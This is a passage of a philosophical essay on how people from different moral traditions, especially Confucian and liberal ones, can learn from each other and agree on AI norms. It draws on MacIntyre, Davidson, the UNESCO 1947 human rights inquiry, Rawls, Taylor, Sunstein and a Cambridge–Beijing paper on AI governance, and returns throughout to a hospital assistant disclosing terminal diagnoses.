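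Other critics think MacIntyre's theory depends on the standards of his own tradition and so never escapes relativism, but *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) argues that they are mistaken. For people trying to agree on AI norms, it matters more that MacIntyre describes a contest that one side can lose. Learning can also mean adding to a view rather than giving it up. Vallor, for example, wasn't in a crisis when she took up *bodhicitta*, and she didn't become a Buddhist. In comparing MacIntyre with Hegel, the political theorist Tony Burns contrasts "either-or" thinking, which makes us choose between rival positions, with "both-and" thinking, which combines them. MacIntyre's own history includes a combination, since one of his four main examples is a Scottish tradition that blended Calvinist and Aristotelian ideas.

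### What Davidson's objection leaves standing

Two traditions are incommensurable, in the sense MacIntyre took from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, if they have no common measure (*How can traditions be commensurable*, 2018). The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that much talk of incommensurability made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he took Kuhn to mean that people on the two sides cannot translate each other's language, and he argued that the idea of a wholly untranslatable language is empty.

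Davidson argues that we can't treat a stranger's noises as speech unless we credit her with beliefs and intentions. We can't credit her with any detailed belief unless we can interpret her words, and we can't begin to interpret them unless we assume that she is right about most things, because otherwise we would have nothing to match her sentences against. He concludes that any good evidence that she has a language is also evidence that we can translate much of it. He calls the assumption that she is mostly right charity, and says that it is "not an option" but a condition of understanding anyone.

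Every day we reinterpret people's words rather than assume they are mistaken. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", we usually conclude that he uses the word differently, not that he has misjudged where the mast is. Davidson also observes that people who believe in untranslatable conceptual schemes translate them anyway. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, used English to explain a Hopi metaphysics that he considered incompatible with English.

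Something similar happens with MacIntyre's example of a badly given present. Sim describes the fault in a few lines of English, and a reader who has never heard of *li* can see it, so Aristotelians can come to see it too. MacIntyre could accept this, because his theory depends on people who understand both traditions. But an Aristotelian who understands what is wrong with the one-handed gift may still deny that it is a moral fault, and the two traditions may have no shared test to settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this distinction between incommensurability of meaning and incommensurability of evaluation. Davidson's argument weakens the case for the first but leaves the case for the second mostly unaffected.

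It also makes a missing word less important. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his disciples, has no equivalent of the word "justice", but the scholar Erin Cline finds a concern with justice in its passages about poverty, the distribution of wealth and fair-mindedness.

People can share a value and still rank it very differently. Some philosophers therefore go too far when they use Davidson's argument to claim that all cultures must agree on most moral questions, or we couldn't recognise their beliefs as moral at all. Most cultures teach children to honour their parents. In the *Analects*, Confucius's disciple Zengzi, gravely ill, asks his students to look at his hands and feet. He has kept his body intact all his life as a duty to the parents who gave it to him, and he can be sure only now that he has succeeded. An American reader can understand this and even be moved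 by it without thinking that anyone owes their parents so much.

Davidson allowed for local failures of translation, which make sense against a background of success. He added that no general principle can settle whether such a failure reflects a difference in people's concepts or in their beliefs. The daughter who told her mother that she had a lump in her stomach may mean something unusual by "lie", or she may think some lies are right.

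### Learning without leaving home

The American philosopher Stephen Angle calls his way of working "rooted global philosophy". A philosopher who works this way stays inside one living tradition and answers to its standards, but looks to other traditions for ideas and criticism. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Confucian Ethics* gives an example. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg had made a very broad case for individual rights. Craig Ihara, whose roots are in Western moral philosophy, used ideas from Confucianism to show that it was too broad. His readers didn't have to become Confucians to see the point, and they better understood when and why rights matter.

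A thinker rooted in one tradition may find that others in that tradition disagree. Angle defends a progressive Confucianism. According to *Replacing Liberal Confucianism with Progressive Confucianism*, many who hold this view treat criticism of oppression, including problematic rituals, as a crucial step towards moral progress. During a sabbatical in Beijing in 2016–17, he organised eight dialogues about what Confucianism means today, mostly at Renmin University. Wesleyan University's *Angle's New Book Debates Critical Questions About Confucianism* (2025) notes that most of the Chinese Confucians he debated took a quite conservative view of their tradition. If an American professor and an AI company agreed on a progressive Confucian norm, these Confucians could object that no Confucian had agreed to it.

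Experts also dispute Angle's reading of the Neo-Confucian texts. In a review of his book *Sagehood*, Kai Marchal objects that it presents Neo-Confucians as virtue ethicists, when twentieth-century Chinese scholars more often read them as philosophers of duty. If Angle has made the Neo-Confucians more like Aristotle than they were, Western readers may be learning their own tradition's ideas rather than those of another.

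In *The Need for Confucianism*, Angle distinguishes the claim that theorists in China must base their work on Confucian values from the more modest claim that doing so would be valuable. A dialogue on AI requires only the second claim.

Even if each side learns, they may never arrive at the same morality. David Wong (2023) argues in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* that we should expect this. He compares moralities centred on relationship and community with moralities centred on personal autonomy and rights, and argues that no single morality is the true or most justified one. But he doesn't accept all of them. On his view, people developed moralities to promote and regulate cooperation and to help individuals keep their own motives in some kind of order. A morality that does these things badly is inadequate, however old it is, and the adequate ones form a "bounded plurality".

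Wong's evidence includes what he calls moral ambivalence. *Natural Moralities*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of an earlier book by Wong, describes disagreements in which people accept the same basic values but differ over which matter more. Wong thinks human nature and the need to cooperate explain why moralities have so much in common, but are too broad to show that one is best. In the hospital case, both a family-centred rule and a patient-centred rule could therefore be defensible. A rule that let relatives deceive the woman for their own gain would be much harder to defend, since people can hardly cooperate within a family they can't trust.

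An obvious worry about Wong's view is that someone has to say where the bounds are. He tests the view on female genital cutting and abortion, where people disagree about exactly that. His functional standard assumes less than liberalism does, but it isn't neutral among all moral views. A believer who thinks that morality exists to obey God will not accept that its purpose is to support cooperation. Still, Wong's view gives people a reason to keep talking when they don't expect to agree. He argues on ethical grounds for extended inquiry into moral views that rival one's own, because if more than one morality can be adequate, an opponent may have worked out something well that we have neglected.

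### Expecting agreement or planning for disagreement

Many people who promote dialogue hope that mutual learning would eventually lead people to the same values, if they talked for long enough with good information and no coercion. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. These researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think it underlies much alignment research. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

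They reject the axiom, or at least decline to build on it. Some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time. Societies hold together anyway, because people have courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. A litigant may obey a ruling she thinks wrong because she accepts the court's authority, or because the police will enforce it. The paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who said moral progress is more like sewing a large patchwork quilt than getting a clearer view of some deep truth.

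For AI they recommend four design principles:

- Contextual grounding: the system has information about where it is, whom it is talking to and what the local customs are.
- Community customisation: communities can shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: the system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- Polycentric governance: users, developers, platforms and regulators each have some authority, and no one of them has it all.

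Different assistants could still share a single base model, whose provider would maintain basic safety limits while others adapted it to local use. A hospital in Nanjing and one in Boston could then have assistants that handle bad news differently.

But people in Nanjing also disagree about whether to tell patients bad news. "Community customisation" doesn't specify whether the relevant community is the patient, her children or the medical staff, and whoever decides that largely settles the dispute. Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists, arguing that one can study ways of living together rigorously whatever the local norms are. This only partly answers the objection, because they accept that coercion and inertia can also keep a society stable, and a ward where nobody ever tells a patient the truth may be very stable.

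Leibo and colleagues are more convincing when they treat convergence as something to study rather than assume. Mutual learning doesn't require convergence, since two people can each improve their own view and still end up as far apart as they began. Leibo and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. A developer who plans for lasting disagreement could easily put every dispute in the second group and stop listening to arguments, while one who expects convergence may be tempted to treat everyone who holds out as confused. It seems best to build systems that can work without full agreement while continuing to debate the disagreements.

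### The diagnosis again

Suppose a hospital asks a Confucian scholar and a liberal bioethicist to write a rule for its AI assistant on disclosing terminal diagnoses. The scholar at first thinks devoted children should keep the news from a dying mother and bear it themselves. The bioethicist thinks the information belongs to the patient, so the assistant should answer when the patient asks.

The bioethicist tells the scholar about the father who went quiet after searching his symptoms online, and about the evidence that most Chinese cancer patients want to know. These facts trouble the scholar by his own standard, because devotion is supposed to serve the parent, and this parent is frightened and alone with what he has found out. Liberals also have an explanation for what went wrong, which is that people who decide for someone else often mistake their own fears for that person's interests.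 The scholar concludes that a devoted child should find out early what the parent wants to know. His reason is still devotion rather than liberalism, and he still thinks that children owe a dying parent much more than information.

Then the scholar tells the bioethicist about the relatives in Hu and colleagues' interviews who broke the news in stages. Her standard is the patient's own choice. If a woman alone in her room at eleven at night asks the assistant a vague question and gets a full prognosis, the assistant has been honest, but the woman has had no chance to choose how much to hear, when, or who should be with her. The scholar can explain that liberals overlook this because they tend to picture the person choosing as if she were alone, when she is also somebody's mother and may want to decide as one. Still reasoning from the patient's choice, the bioethicist concludes that the assistant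 should first ask what the patient wants to know now and whether she would like her daughter there.

Both have changed their minds, and they can now agree, for different reasons, on a rule of asking early and letting the patient set the pace. They still disagree about the case of a woman whom nobody asked in time, but this disagreement is smaller than the one they started with, and further talk may or may not resolve it.

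If a Confucian scholar and an American both change their positions after a discussion, one could test whether they learned from each other by asking each to defend the change to colleagues at home. The scholar has learned something his tradition can use if he can persuade other Confucians by talking about what children owe their parents, but he has made a concession if all he can tell them is that the American insisted.

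Real dialogues rarely leave such a clear record, but four questions can be put to any of them:

1. Who spoke for whom? A speaker may represent a government, a school of thought or only herself, and other members of her tradition may reject what she agreed to.
2. Whose view changed, and for what reasons? A warm closing statement is poor evidence. It is better to compare what someone held before and after, and to find the argument that moved them.
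3. What kind of agreement resulted? The parties may share reasons, have different reasons, share only words or have made a bargain, and hard cases usually show which.
4. What rule or system changed? The answer might be a law, a company's guidelines or the way a model replies to a patient, and it might be nothing.

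## UNESCO's 1947 inquiry: agreeing on human rights for different reasons

Anyone who hopes to base AI norms on many traditions can point to UNESCO's 1947 inquiry as a precedent. UNESCO, then the UN's new agency for education, science and culture, asked thinkers around the world what human rights are based on. In December 1948, the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. UNESCO sought worldwide agreement again with its 2021 Recommendation on AI, and some scholars still cite the 1947 inquiry as proof that the world's traditions share the principles behind human rights.

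UNESCO's first director-general, the biologist Julian Huxley, wanted the agency to help create a "single world culture". The UN's Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, was to draft an international bill of rights, but nobody had settled which moral principles the bill should rest on. Huxley and a young French philosopher, Jacques Havet, thought UNESCO could supply them. In March and April 1947 they sent out a short history of earlier declarations and a list of rights for comment.

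The anthropologist Mark Goodale, in the UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), estimates that UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 of these surveys and got about 60 replies. In *Communication Addressed by the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, Havet (1947) told Roosevelt that UNESCO had written to about 150 philosophers and received about 70 replies. By either count, more than half didn't reply.

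### What the replies said

Lo Chung-Shu, a philosopher from Chengdu, began by noting that Chinese had no ready equivalent for "rights" and that the term writers had settled on literally meant "power and interest". But he argued that the Chinese had claimed rights without the word. A ruler owed it to Heaven to look after the people, and they could overthrow one who didn't. In ordinary life Confucians stressed duties to one's neighbour, and if everyone fulfilled them, nobody's rights would suffer. Lo also criticised this arrangement because it made people's welfare depend on the goodwill of a ruling class "much inclined to fail in their duties". Decades later, MacIntyre argued for a similar reason that Confucians need enforceable rights.

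The Indian political scientist S. V. Puntambekar offered ten "freedoms and virtues" drawn from Manu, the legendary Hindu lawgiver, and the Buddha. Five are assurances that society owes people, such as freedom from violence and from want. The other five are qualities that individuals need, such as compassion and knowledge. He thought that freedoms without virtues would lead to chaos. Writing in May 1947, three months before the partition of India, he was gloomy about his own country, where he saw no human beings, only "religious men, racial men, caste men or group men". Humayun Kabir, an Indian poet and politician who wrote about the Islamic tradition, was more hopeful and declared that divergent conceptions of human rights were "gone for good".

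Several Europeans were less sure that there was anything to agree on. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce replied that critics had already destroyed the theory of natural rights. The British critic Herbert Read doubted that rights existed on a universal scale, because the words could not cross borders "without ambiguity and misunderstanding". Leonard Barnes, a British opponent of colonialism, thought that people declare the rights they have been denied, so slaves demand liberty and outcasts demand fraternity. If Barnes was right, people with similar grievances might agree on a list of rights even when their traditions had little in common.

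The respondents wrote to UNESCO, not to one another, so they had little chance to learn from each other. The only real discussion took place in Paris in late June, among a committee of eight experts. Lo was the only one from outside Europe and the United States. The committee's report was unsigned, but the American philosopher Richard McKeon wrote it. According to *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale's collection of the survey papers, the report largely reflects McKeon's views.

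### Maritain's conclusion

The best-known lesson from the inquiry comes from Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who answered the survey and wrote the introduction to the selection of replies that UNESCO published in 1949. In a speech to UNESCO's conference in Mexico City in November 1947, which appears in *The Range of Reason* (Jacques Maritain Center), he said that people no longer had any common foundation for their theories and that looking for one would fail. But because UNESCO's purpose was practical, he argued, its members needed to agree only about what to do.

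Maritain was certain that his own justification of human rights was the only true one, but he accepted that a rationalist would be just as certain of hers. The two would argue over their justifications and still affirm the same rights. In *Man and the State* (1951), he recalled how people with violently opposed ideologies had explained their agreement on a draft list of rights: "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why" (quoted in the Catholic Herald).

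Maritain still thought the reasons mattered. He said it was "essentially important" to know which side was right, and denied only that one side could make the other accept its reasons before they worked together.

His argument is narrower than people often suppose. He imagines a Christian and a rationalist who both already believe in the "democratic charter", and he describes principles that "free peoples" recognise. His argument explains how people who accept human rights can cooperate despite their differences, but it is much less useful to someone dealing with a government or a cleric who rejects some of those rights.

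Maritain's two believers may have agreed only in words. On MacIntyre's view of traditions, a moral word gets its meaning from the theory around it, so the Christian and the rationalist may mean different things by "dignity". MacIntyre also dismissed human rights as fictions in *After Virtue* (1981).

### From *ren* to "conscience"

Some of the Declaration's drafters had studied several traditions, so the group did not need UNESCO to introduce it to them. P. C. Chang, the Commission's Chinese vice-chair, was a philosopher and theatre director who had studied at Columbia University under the American pragmatist John Dewey. On 17 June 1947 the drafting committee discussed a French text of Article 1 that described human beings as brothers endowed with reason. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 8th meeting* (1947), Chang wanted to add an idea that translates literally from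 Chinese as "two-man-mindedness". He offered "sympathy" or "consciousness of his fellow men" as English equivalents. The idea was *ren*, the Confucian virtue of humaneness. Roosevelt immediately suggested a sentence saying that people with reason must also have an "additional sense of understanding" of those around them.

The final Article 1 says that human beings are "endowed with reason and conscience" and should treat one another "in a spirit of brotherhood". The minutes show a more complicated history than the usual account, given in *The Day Confucius Went to the United Nations*, in which the committee chose "conscience" to capture *ren* and added "brotherhood" for emphasis. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 13th meeting* (1947), the British delegate, Geoffrey Wilson, proposed "reason and conscience" three days after Chang's first suggestion, as an amendment to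 an Australian draft. Chang agreed but said there should also be a word with a moral significance, though the wording he then proposed did not add one. The French delegate, René Cassin, had already put brotherhood in his text, with the French Revolution's "fraternity" in mind. Wilson had been in the room when Chang made his first suggestion and may well have been responding to it, but the minutes don't give his reasons.

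The final text of the Declaration kept Chang's point that a moral capacity, as well as reason, makes people human. Roth (2022), in *P.C. Chang and the Quest for a Global Ethic*, connects this with Mencius (Mengzi), for whom heart and mind together characterise humanity. The Chinese version now translates "conscience" as *liangxin*, a word that appears in the *Mencius*, so Chinese readers may find more of Chang's meaning in it than English readers can in "conscience".

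The word "conscience" lost the reference to other people in *ren*. The Chinese character for *ren* combines "person" with "two", and on a traditional reading people can be humane only together. A conscience belongs to one person, so a castaway can have one, and a conscientious objector can use hers to defy everybody else. "Brotherhood" does refer to other people, but as advice on how to behave, whereas Chang had wanted awareness of others in the description of what a human being is.

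Deleting "conscience" from Article 1 would probably not change any right in the Declaration. By that test, the drafters borrowed an idea from Confucianism without learning much from it. Chang probably had more influence on what the Declaration leaves out. Tse recounts in *Chinese have no concept of human rights* how Chang kept out a reference to "the law of nature" and argued that relying too heavily on Christianity amounted to religious intolerance. His main opponent was Charles Malik of Lebanon, an admirer of Thomas Aquinas. After Malik had talked at length about Aquinas in Roosevelt's apartment, Chang muttered that the group might spend a few months studying Chinese philosophy. Chang thought that a single justification would make the Declaration easy to dismiss as merely Western. Roth shows that he also tried to find wording that believers could accept on their own terms.

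The Nationalist government that had sent Chang was busy with a civil war and communicated with him very little, so he was not simply speaking for China. Nor was he simply speaking for Confucianism. Liou (2019), in *The Evolution of Educator P.-C. Chang's Thinking*, concludes that anyone assessing him should start from his Western learning, and that he did more to make the Declaration universal than to make it Confucian.

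### Rawls, Taylor and Sunstein

Philosophers and lawyers later developed several theories of how people can agree for different reasons, and researchers in Cambridge and Beijing have applied them to cooperation on AI. The theories differ over how much people need to have in common to agree.

Rawls requires the most agreement. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he asked how a democracy can last when its citizens hold conflicting religions and philosophies. His answer was an overlapping consensus on a "political conception" of justice. The conception includes principles for the main institutions and the ideas behind them, above all that society is a fair system of cooperation among free and equal citizens. Each citizen supports it for deeper reasons of her own, so she wouldn't drop it, as she might a bargain, once her side became strong enough. When citizens argue about basic constitutional questions,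 they are supposed to rely on the shared political ideas, not on scripture or Kant, so up to a point they share reasons as well as principles.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought this was too much to expect of the whole world. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999), he separated norms of conduct from the legal forms that enforce them and the beliefs that justify them. People could share the norms while differing on the other two. His main example was a group of reformist Buddhists in Thailand, who could support democracy and human rights because they believed in non-violence and in each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment. They didn't need the Western picture of an individual who owns rights and can claim them in court. Taylor wanted people to go on to understand one another's reasons, because he expected their agreement to remain fragile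 until they did. He therefore saw mutual learning as coming mostly after agreement.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges who disagree about the purpose of law can still agree on who should win a case, and often on a modest rule that explains the result, by saying no more than they have to. He noted that people can also accept an abstraction such as free speech but disagree about what it protects. He put more trust in agreement about particulars, because nobody has to give up a deep conviction to reach it and a later court can correct it more easily than a grand theory.

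In the case of the hospital assistant, Rawls would want the liberal and the Confucian to share an idea of patients as free and equal citizens, and to derive the rule on disclosure from it. Taylor would be satisfied if both held that nobody may deceive a patient who wants to know, even if a court enforced this in Boston and a hospital's family mediator enforced it in Nanjing. On Sunstein's approach, they might agree only that the assistant should answer this particular woman tonight, and decide about other patients later.

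Roth applies Rawls's term to the Declaration, but he means a convergence that reasonable people could reach through discussion, not one the delegates had already reached. Taylor's account seems to fit better. The 48 governments that voted for the text agreed on a list of rights, but it's doubtful that they all shared much of a political conception, though Roosevelt, Malik and Chang may have.

### The legend and the objectors

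In 2005 Goodale told a political theorist at a meeting in Berlin that anthropologists' evidence didn't support the universality of human rights. The theorist answered that UNESCO's philosophers had proved human rights were universal in 1947. Goodale writes in *Letters to the Contrary* that he went to the archives because almost every reference to this proof led back to one chapter of a 2001 book by the legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon, who had relied mainly on UNESCO's own 1949 volume.

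UNESCO had printed 30 of the replies, and Goodale found 22 more. He also found thoughtful refusals, including one from Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. The inquiry was narrower and much less influential than its reputation suggests. When the Commission on Human Rights considered UNESCO's report in Geneva in December 1947, it voted 8–4, with one abstention, not to distribute it to member states or use it in the drafting. According to Goodale, most members apparently hadn't known about the survey, and some were angry. Havet's letter to Roosevelt, written during that session, gives a different impression. In it, he lists a year of contacts between the two bodies and assures her that UNESCO's findings would not bind the Commission "in any way".

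*The Myth of Universality* (2018) places the survey's rediscovery in the late 1990s, when people were arguing fiercely over the origins and legitimacy of human rights. The survey was useful in that argument, but 52 replies from people UNESCO had picked could not have shown what the world's cultures believe. This weakens the legend more than it weakens Maritain's argument that people can agree for different reasons, which didn't need a representative sample. Goodale values the replies and thinks they probably contain a wider range of views than the Commission's debates.

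The 1949 volume left out one of the sharpest replies, from the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits, who asked how a declaration could apply to everybody without simply stating the values of Western Europe and America. He revised his text for the American Anthropological Association, whose executive board published it in 1947 as its *Statement on Human Rights*. Goodale found a letter showing that the Statement had begun as an answer to UNESCO, though for decades people had treated it as an attack on the Declaration from outside.

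Herskovits had good reasons for suspicion. Colonial powers had used talk of backward peoples to justify taking their land and labour, and slave-owners had signed the American Declaration of Independence. His remedy, the principle that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines ...", is much less convincing. It would leave a woman whose society defines her freedom as obedience to her husband with no grounds for complaint. Herskovits recognised that governments could be repressive and hoped that a people's deeper values could restrain them, but sometimes those values are the problem. His principle is also as universal as anything in the Universal Declaration, since it gives every society the same right to live by its own traditions.

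Similar arguments returned in the 1990s in the dispute over "Asian values". In 1993 Asian governments meeting in Bangkok accepted that human rights were universal, but wanted each region's history, culture and religion considered. Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean ambassador, argued that the extent of people's rights depends on "the historical experiences of particular peoples". Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, thought this was a sophisticated excuse for authoritarian rule. Sen's evidence about Asia's many traditions counts against Kausikan. So does Tse's account of high-school students marching in Chongqing in 1946 to demand that the Nationalist government guarantee human rights.

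But Neier conceded that different traditions interpret human rights differently. The two men disagreed about how far interpretation could go and who should decide when it had gone too far, but neither called for abandoning the Declaration.

### When somebody asks why

The main weakness of all such agreements is that the text leaves out the parties' reasons, which matter again when somebody has to apply it to a new case.

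The drafters themselves ran into this problem when they discussed property. Malik thought it self-evident that nobody can live without some property. Wilson suggested a right to as much as a person needs to reach their country's average standard of living. Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile wanted to recognise the community's rights over all property, and Ralph Harry of Australia wondered whether to leave the subject out. The final Article 17 says that everyone has the right to own property and that nobody shall be "arbitrarily" deprived of it. A liberal and a socialist can both sign that, but if a government then nationalises a mine, they will disagree about whether the seizure was arbitrary. To settle that disagreement, they will have to say what property is for.

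Article 5 of the Universal Declaration forbids "cruel, inhuman or degrading" punishment. In 1994 Singapore caned an American teenager, Michael Fay, for vandalism, despite a plea from President Clinton. Singapore's leaders held that caning protected the public and that critics were in no position to lecture them about crime. They didn't defend degrading punishment itself. Someone who objects to degrading punishment because it violates an individual's dignity will probably condemn the caning, but someone who thinks punishment should restore order and teach the offender shame may not.

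Stating the reason for a right in the text can also be dangerous. Vladimir Koretsky, the Soviet delegate, pointed out that an early draft had based the right to life on people being endowed with reason. He said that fascists had murdered people with mental disabilities, and that readers might take the wording to justify those murders. His objection makes Chang's exclusion of contested foundations look wiser, because even a reason that all the drafters accept can leave out people who are not among them.

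Sunstein's theory suggests in reply that interpretation can also proceed case by case. Judges in common-law countries decide the dispute in front of them by comparing it with earlier ones, and leave the theory for later. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights considered whether the Isle of Man had degraded a fifteen-year-old boy by having him birched. The island's government said that local people supported birching. The Court still ruled the punishment degrading, without having to settle whether human dignity comes from God, reason or fellow-feeling, and each such ruling makes the next case a little easier.

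Case-by-case judgement works well where people accept a court's authority. Britain had agreed to be bound by the European Court, but Singapore had no comparable court above it, and the Declaration did not create one. Judging case by case also still requires some reasons. To say that caning is like birching, a judge must have some idea of what was wrong with birching, though she may not need a whole philosophy.

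A developer who tried the method on the hospital assistant could ask the liberal and the Confucian to settle a hundred cases together, then train the model on their answers. But patients would soon raise cases unlike any of the hundred, and the assistant would have to reply before the two could confer. It would extend their rulings by whatever pattern it had learned in training, which might reflect the liberal's reason, the Confucian's, or one that neither would recognise.

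## The Cambridge and Beijing project: misunderstanding or real disagreement

When a Confucian and a liberal disagree about what the hospital assistant should do, one of them may have misunderstood the other. In 2020, scholars in Cambridge and Beijing argued that such misunderstandings account for more of the tension over AI between East Asia and the West than people usually suppose.

The group had held a workshop on 11 and 12 July 2019, with participants from British, Chinese and Japanese universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Berggruen Institute's China centre. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and Yang Liu at Cambridge, and Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu in Beijing, drew on it in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), which they also published in Chinese. They didn't claim that the participants represented their regions. The workshop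 followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not who said it, so outsiders can't tell whether anybody changed their mind.

The paper does include two remarks from the workshop. In the first, several participants said they knew of meetings on Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese people. In the second, several Chinese scholars said that people in China tend to treat the United States as the whole of the West. The second remark is more useful, because these scholars were criticising their own side.

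### From mistrust to cooperation

The argument has four steps:

1. Mistrust is one of the biggest barriers to international cooperation on AI, especially between China and the United States.
2. Much of this mistrust rests on misperception, so scholars can reduce it by finding out what people in other countries actually think and do.
3. Countries don't need to agree about everything. Some uses of AI need common rules, while for others each region can make its own.
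4. Where countries do need a common rule, they can accept it without sharing the values behind it, as in Rawls's overlapping consensus and Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements.

The paper's best example of misperception is a mistranslation. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan for developing AI. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, takes it to mean that China would become "a primary AI innovation center" by 2030, but some English translations had "the world's primary" centre. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would "dominate the industries of AI". American estimates of China's public spending on AI research may also have been wrong by a factor of ten.

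A better translation might not have changed much, though. Gabbott points out in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that Schmidt's venture capital firm had invested in companies that won large federal contracts. ÓhÉigeartaigh told her that if there was a race, it was between American technology companies, and that many technologists exaggerated the Chinese threat to justify releasing products quickly. If he is right, some misunderstandings survive because they are useful to somebody, and correcting them in an academic journal will do little. The 2020 paper mostly leaves power for later research, but it's hard to explain why misperceptions last without considering power.

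### Four disputes

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give examples of mistrust that they attribute to misunderstanding, but they don't measure how much of the mistrust comes from it. Each example can be checked separately to see whether people would still disagree once they had the facts.

Many Westerners assume that people in China care little about data privacy and that the law there hardly protects it. In reply, the paper points out that China's Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 of them that November for failing to meet privacy standards. The Beijing AI Principles, from the same year, call for respect for privacy, dignity and autonomy. Privacy laws also differ a good deal between the United States and Europe, and in 2023 the United States still had no federal law covering all kinds of personal data.

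So it is factually wrong to contrast a West that values privacy with an East that is indifferent to it. But the ministry that banned the apps also runs the police. The bans may protect people from companies, but they don't show what protects people from the state. A woman in Shanghai may value her privacy as highly as any European and still have no way to stop the police from reading her messages. That part of the dispute is about power, but the dispute is also about values, because people rank privacy differently against security. Nobody can infer that ranking from what a government does.

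China's social credit system is the clearest case of a factual mistake. The system was a collection of separate schemes, but Western commentators often described it as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Financial institutions issued most of the scores, and many of the measures targeted fraud and corruption in local government. The paper quotes other researchers who noted that blacklists and widespread surveillance already existed in democracies such as the United States.

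The blacklists remain a concern even after the mistake about a single score is corrected. A man blacklisted over a debt he says he has already paid needs to know who can see the list, what it stops him from doing and whether an independent judge will hear his appeal. An American in the same position would need to know the same things, so the existence of American blacklists doesn't make the Chinese ones harmless. The paper accepts that there are probably genuine reasons for concern about the system, and suggests that people could discuss them more productively if they first described it accurately, which seems right.

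Military AI is different because common rules are crucial there, according to the paper. Automated targeting could breach humanitarian law, and weapons that react faster than people can think could turn an incident into a war. Each country may gain an advantage from such weapons, but all may be less safe once every country has them. The paper reports that 28 countries supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons. China supported banning their use on the battlefield but not their development or production, and the United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and France opposed a ban.

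Nobody could have predicted that list from moral traditions. American and Russian generals probably understand each other's reasons well, which is why neither side wants to give the weapons up first. The dispute is over power, and any treaty would be a bargain that depended on inspection. Experts can still help, as American and Soviet arms-control specialists did during the Cold War by developing a shared understanding of the nuclear danger. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the paper cites as proof that countries can agree without sharing values, is a less convincing example because no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

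They give health care as an example of an area that may need regional rules, because people in different cultures may weigh the same considerations differently. The liberal and the Confucian do hold different values about terminal diagnoses, though their disagreement also involves facts and power. But a regional rule has the same weakness as Leibo and colleagues' community customisation, since it could hand the decision to the dying woman's children.

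In two of the four cases, better information removes a good part of the dispute. In the military case it removes almost none, and in the hospital case it helps mainly if somebody asks the patient. Misunderstanding may well matter more than people suppose, as the paper claims, but power could matter even more.

### Culture as an excuse

Once a developer or a treaty allows for regional differences, a government can claim that its abuses are among them. Pak-Hang Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), published in the same journal later that year, describes two ways of doing this. An official can say that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it has a competing one, such as approval of state intervention.

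The usual remedy is to base AI governance on human rights, which researchers at Chatham House, a British foreign-affairs institute, call an "existing and flexible baseline" that people working on AI ethics have largely overlooked. What this requires of a government depends on whether a right is one value among others or a limit on all of them. If privacy is only one value among others, a government can decide that public order matters more, whereas a limit has to be respected however much the government values order. Most rights allow exceptions, but the government has to justify them, and it can't do so just by citing its culture.

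Defenders of the human rights approach want a universal, enforceable framework, but Wong thinks they have neglected the challenge from cultural differences. He argues that they need to consider cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons. In the hospital, the limit might be that nobody may deceive a patient who wants the truth, while who tells her and how would depend on local custom.

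The Cambridge and Beijing scholars have a good answer to the first excuse. They want researchers to check the evidence behind claims about cultural difference, and the evidence can show that an official is misdescribing his own people. If Chinese citizens and scholars demand privacy, a minister can't truthfully say that Chinese culture has no place for it. The misunderstanding thesis can therefore be used to challenge governments that exploit cultural stereotypes as well as foreigners who believe them.

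Wong argued in 2009 that norms which people accept for different reasons risk becoming too "thin" to require anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that a norm is more robust when people can defend it from several outlooks. They share Wong's concern about agreements that have little moral content behind them or that a single culture has forced on others. Their answer works as long as the parties apply the norm in the same way, which the drafters of the Universal Declaration couldn't ensure.

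The paper's position is weakest where a claim about cultural difference is true. Among the causes of mistrust, it mentions the use of AI to track Uighur Muslims in China, alongside American uses of AI in immigration control and criminal sentencing. If a government tracks a minority and surveys show that most of the population approves, the mistrust is justified and doesn't come from a misunderstanding. The paper says that scholars and governments must work out together which matters need a global rule and which can vary. But the government doing the tracking would take part in that discussion, and it would naturally want its treatment of minorities to be left to vary. Ruling this out in advance would require treating at least some rights as limits on what can vary, and the paper doesn't clearly commit to that.

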